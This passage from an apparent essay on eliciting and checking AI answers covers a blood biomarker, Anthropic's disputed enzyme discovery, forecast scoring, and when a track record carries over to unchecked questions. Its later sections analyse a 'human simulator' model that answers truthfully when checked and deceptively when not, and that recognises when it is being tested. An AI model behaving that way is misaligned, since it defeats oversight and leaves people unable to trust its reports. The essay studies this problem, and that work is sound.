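| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing, which would score 0.5. But 25 people are too few to show that it beats the other measures, since the intervals overlap a lot. The final classifier scored 0.51 on data from people with Parkinson's disease, so it does not seem to detect brain disease in general.

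Goodfire warns that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected and not the disease. The new data therefore give some support to a pattern but not to a biological explanation. These are the company's own results, and it says that tests on larger groups are under way. Even so, this case comes closest to what elicitation should achieve. Without asking the model, the researchers found in its activations a possible answer to what distinguishes the blood of people with Alzheimer's. They could then test that answer on other people's blood samples.

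### The enzyme that someone may already have found

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. As with the mathematics, the task came from Anthropic, whose biologists told Claude to search a large database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched for 21 hours, selected 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme. The pattern resembles the one in CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a common gene-editing tool.

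Anthropic's scientists then ran laboratory experiments but have not established what the system does, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* adds that Anthropic acknowledges earlier research had identified the enzyme itself. Anthropic claims that Claude recognised the repeating pattern and the system it suggests.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their findings, but they had used Claude for three years and shared key results with it. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he raises the possibility that Anthropic trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on user transcripts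 and that its biology team has no access to them. Nobody has produced evidence that Mestre's work reached the model.

Mestre's account makes the finding more likely to be true but less likely to be new. If Claude worked independently, two groups reached the same result by different routes, which is good evidence that the pattern is real. If his findings reached Claude, it may only have repeated them. The dispute over OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September is similar. Mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that the company had used their data and ideas, which it denies. Lean could confirm that such a proof is correct, but not where its ideas came from.

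### Forecasts and what a record can show

A forecast avoids part of this difficulty, because nobody can leak an event that has not happened. Researchers record the model's probability p, wait, and score it with a rule such as the Brier score,

$$\text{Brier score}=(p-o)^2$$

where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a model gives each of ten banks an 80 per cent chance of failing, and eight fail. Its average score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16, while a forecaster who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25.

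The score has to be judged over many forecasts, because a single failure does not show whether 80 per cent was the right probability. Even a good record may contain no information that people lacked. If the bond market also put the chance at 80 per cent, a model that copied the market would get the same 0.16. The model's forecasts would have to be more accurate than market forecasts made at the same time to show that it had information the market lacked.

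### When a record carries over

In all of these cases, people could eventually check the answers. Relying on the same methods for answers that nobody will ever check requires an argument, which can start from a good record on checked answers. If a model's error rate were 3 per cent, it would get 100 answers in a row right less than 5 per cent of the time, so an unbroken run of 100 suggests a lower rate. But that conclusion extends to unchecked questions only if they are like the checked ones.

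Whether the questions nobody can check are like the ones people can check depends largely on why nobody can check them. For the question about the sun at an unstaffed weather station, researchers could test the model at stations that have a light sensor, without giving it the sensor's readings. If other stations lack a sensor only because the money ran out, the model should do about as well there, since the reason for the missing sensor has nothing to do with the weather.

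The SmartVault is different, because the thief has fooled the camera, so the owner cannot tell that the diamond is gone. A perfect record on thefts that people noticed is weak evidence of how a model will do on thefts designed to go unnoticed. Mathematics is probably in between. If the results that are hard to formalise tend to have the vaguest arguments, they will be right less often than the success rate on the others suggests.

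### Agreement and testable consequences

Agreement between two methods can add to the evidence from their track records, depending on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose a probe and an honesty-trained model each answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81 per cent of questions and both are wrong on 1 per cent, so an answer they agree on is right 81 times out of 82, or about 99 per cent of the time. Now suppose they make the same mistake on 8 per cent of questions, and each is wrong alone on another 2 per cent. Both are then right on 88 per cent of questions, so an answer they agree on is right 88 times out of 96, or about 92 per cent of the time, which is barely better than the 90 per cent from one method alone.

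Two readings of the same model are likely to share errors, since both depend on what that model believes. Models from different companies may share errors too, because they learned from much of the same human writing. Mestre's group and Anthropic's agents would be a better example of independence, if no information passed between them.

An answer that nobody can check directly may also have consequences that people can. The calculation of Neptune's position, for example, told astronomers where to point a telescope. A general theorem that nobody has verified implies particular cases that a computer can test. How much such a test is worth depends on how likely the result would have been if the answer were false:

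$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{result})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{false})}$$

Suppose the model says the sun was out, and people think there is an even chance that it was. If the sun was out, a nearby solar panel must have produced a lot of power that day. If it wasn't, there was perhaps a one in five chance that something else made the panel produce that much. Finding a high reading in the panel's records then raises the odds that the sun was out from 1:1 to 5:1. In the vault, if the tampering is good enough, everything the owner can observe is equally likely whether or not the diamond is there, so checking doesn't change the odds.

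### A simulator that passes every test

A more general objection is that a model may act as what ARC calls a human simulator, reporting what a human judge would conclude. The confirmed cases count against the simplest form of this objection, that the model only repeats current expert opinion. Nobody had previously proved the theorems that Lean certified, and mathematicians cited by Infobae say that the answers to some questions in the October release went against what experts believed.

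But a simulator could instead report what people would conclude after using every check available to them, from running Lean to waiting for an event. Its record on checkable questions would then be as good as an honest model's, as in the impossibility theorem. Other methods that people had chosen because they succeeded on checkable questions might have learned the same rule, and would then give the same answers. The simulator's answers would also fit every consequence that people could test, because the judge it simulates would have tested them all.

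So no record of confirmed answers can prove that a model is honest about the rest. Likewise, an expert who has always been right where others could check might still deceive them elsewhere. We trust some experts anyway, because we have a fair idea of how they reach their conclusions and why they would or would not lie. To judge whether to trust a model, we need to know how likely training is to produce a simulator of this kind.

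There is some reason to think that training is less likely to produce the simulator than an honest model. To predict that Lean will accept a proof of a hard theorem, the simulator usually has to find the proof, so it has worked out the truth. On a question that nobody can check, it would have to set aside what it had worked out and give the answer that people would find convincing. Reporting the truth in both cases seems simpler, and training may favour simple rules.

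AlphaZero's record of wins is better evidence about its unverified moves than a language model's certified theorems are about its unverified claims, because AlphaZero had no human opinions to fall back on. A language model gets a lot of practice at predicting opinion, so it may have little more to learn in order to answer correctly when someone will check and predict opinion when nobody will. It would also have to tell those two cases apart, and Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that models can already represent something similar, namely whether they are in a test.

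The objection is also stronger for some questions than for others. Few people have opinions about whether the sun was out at a remote station ten years ago, so a simulator would have little to report except its best estimate from the readings. The objection is stronger for the vault, where the camera shows a diamond and everyone who watches the video will conclude that the diamond is safe.
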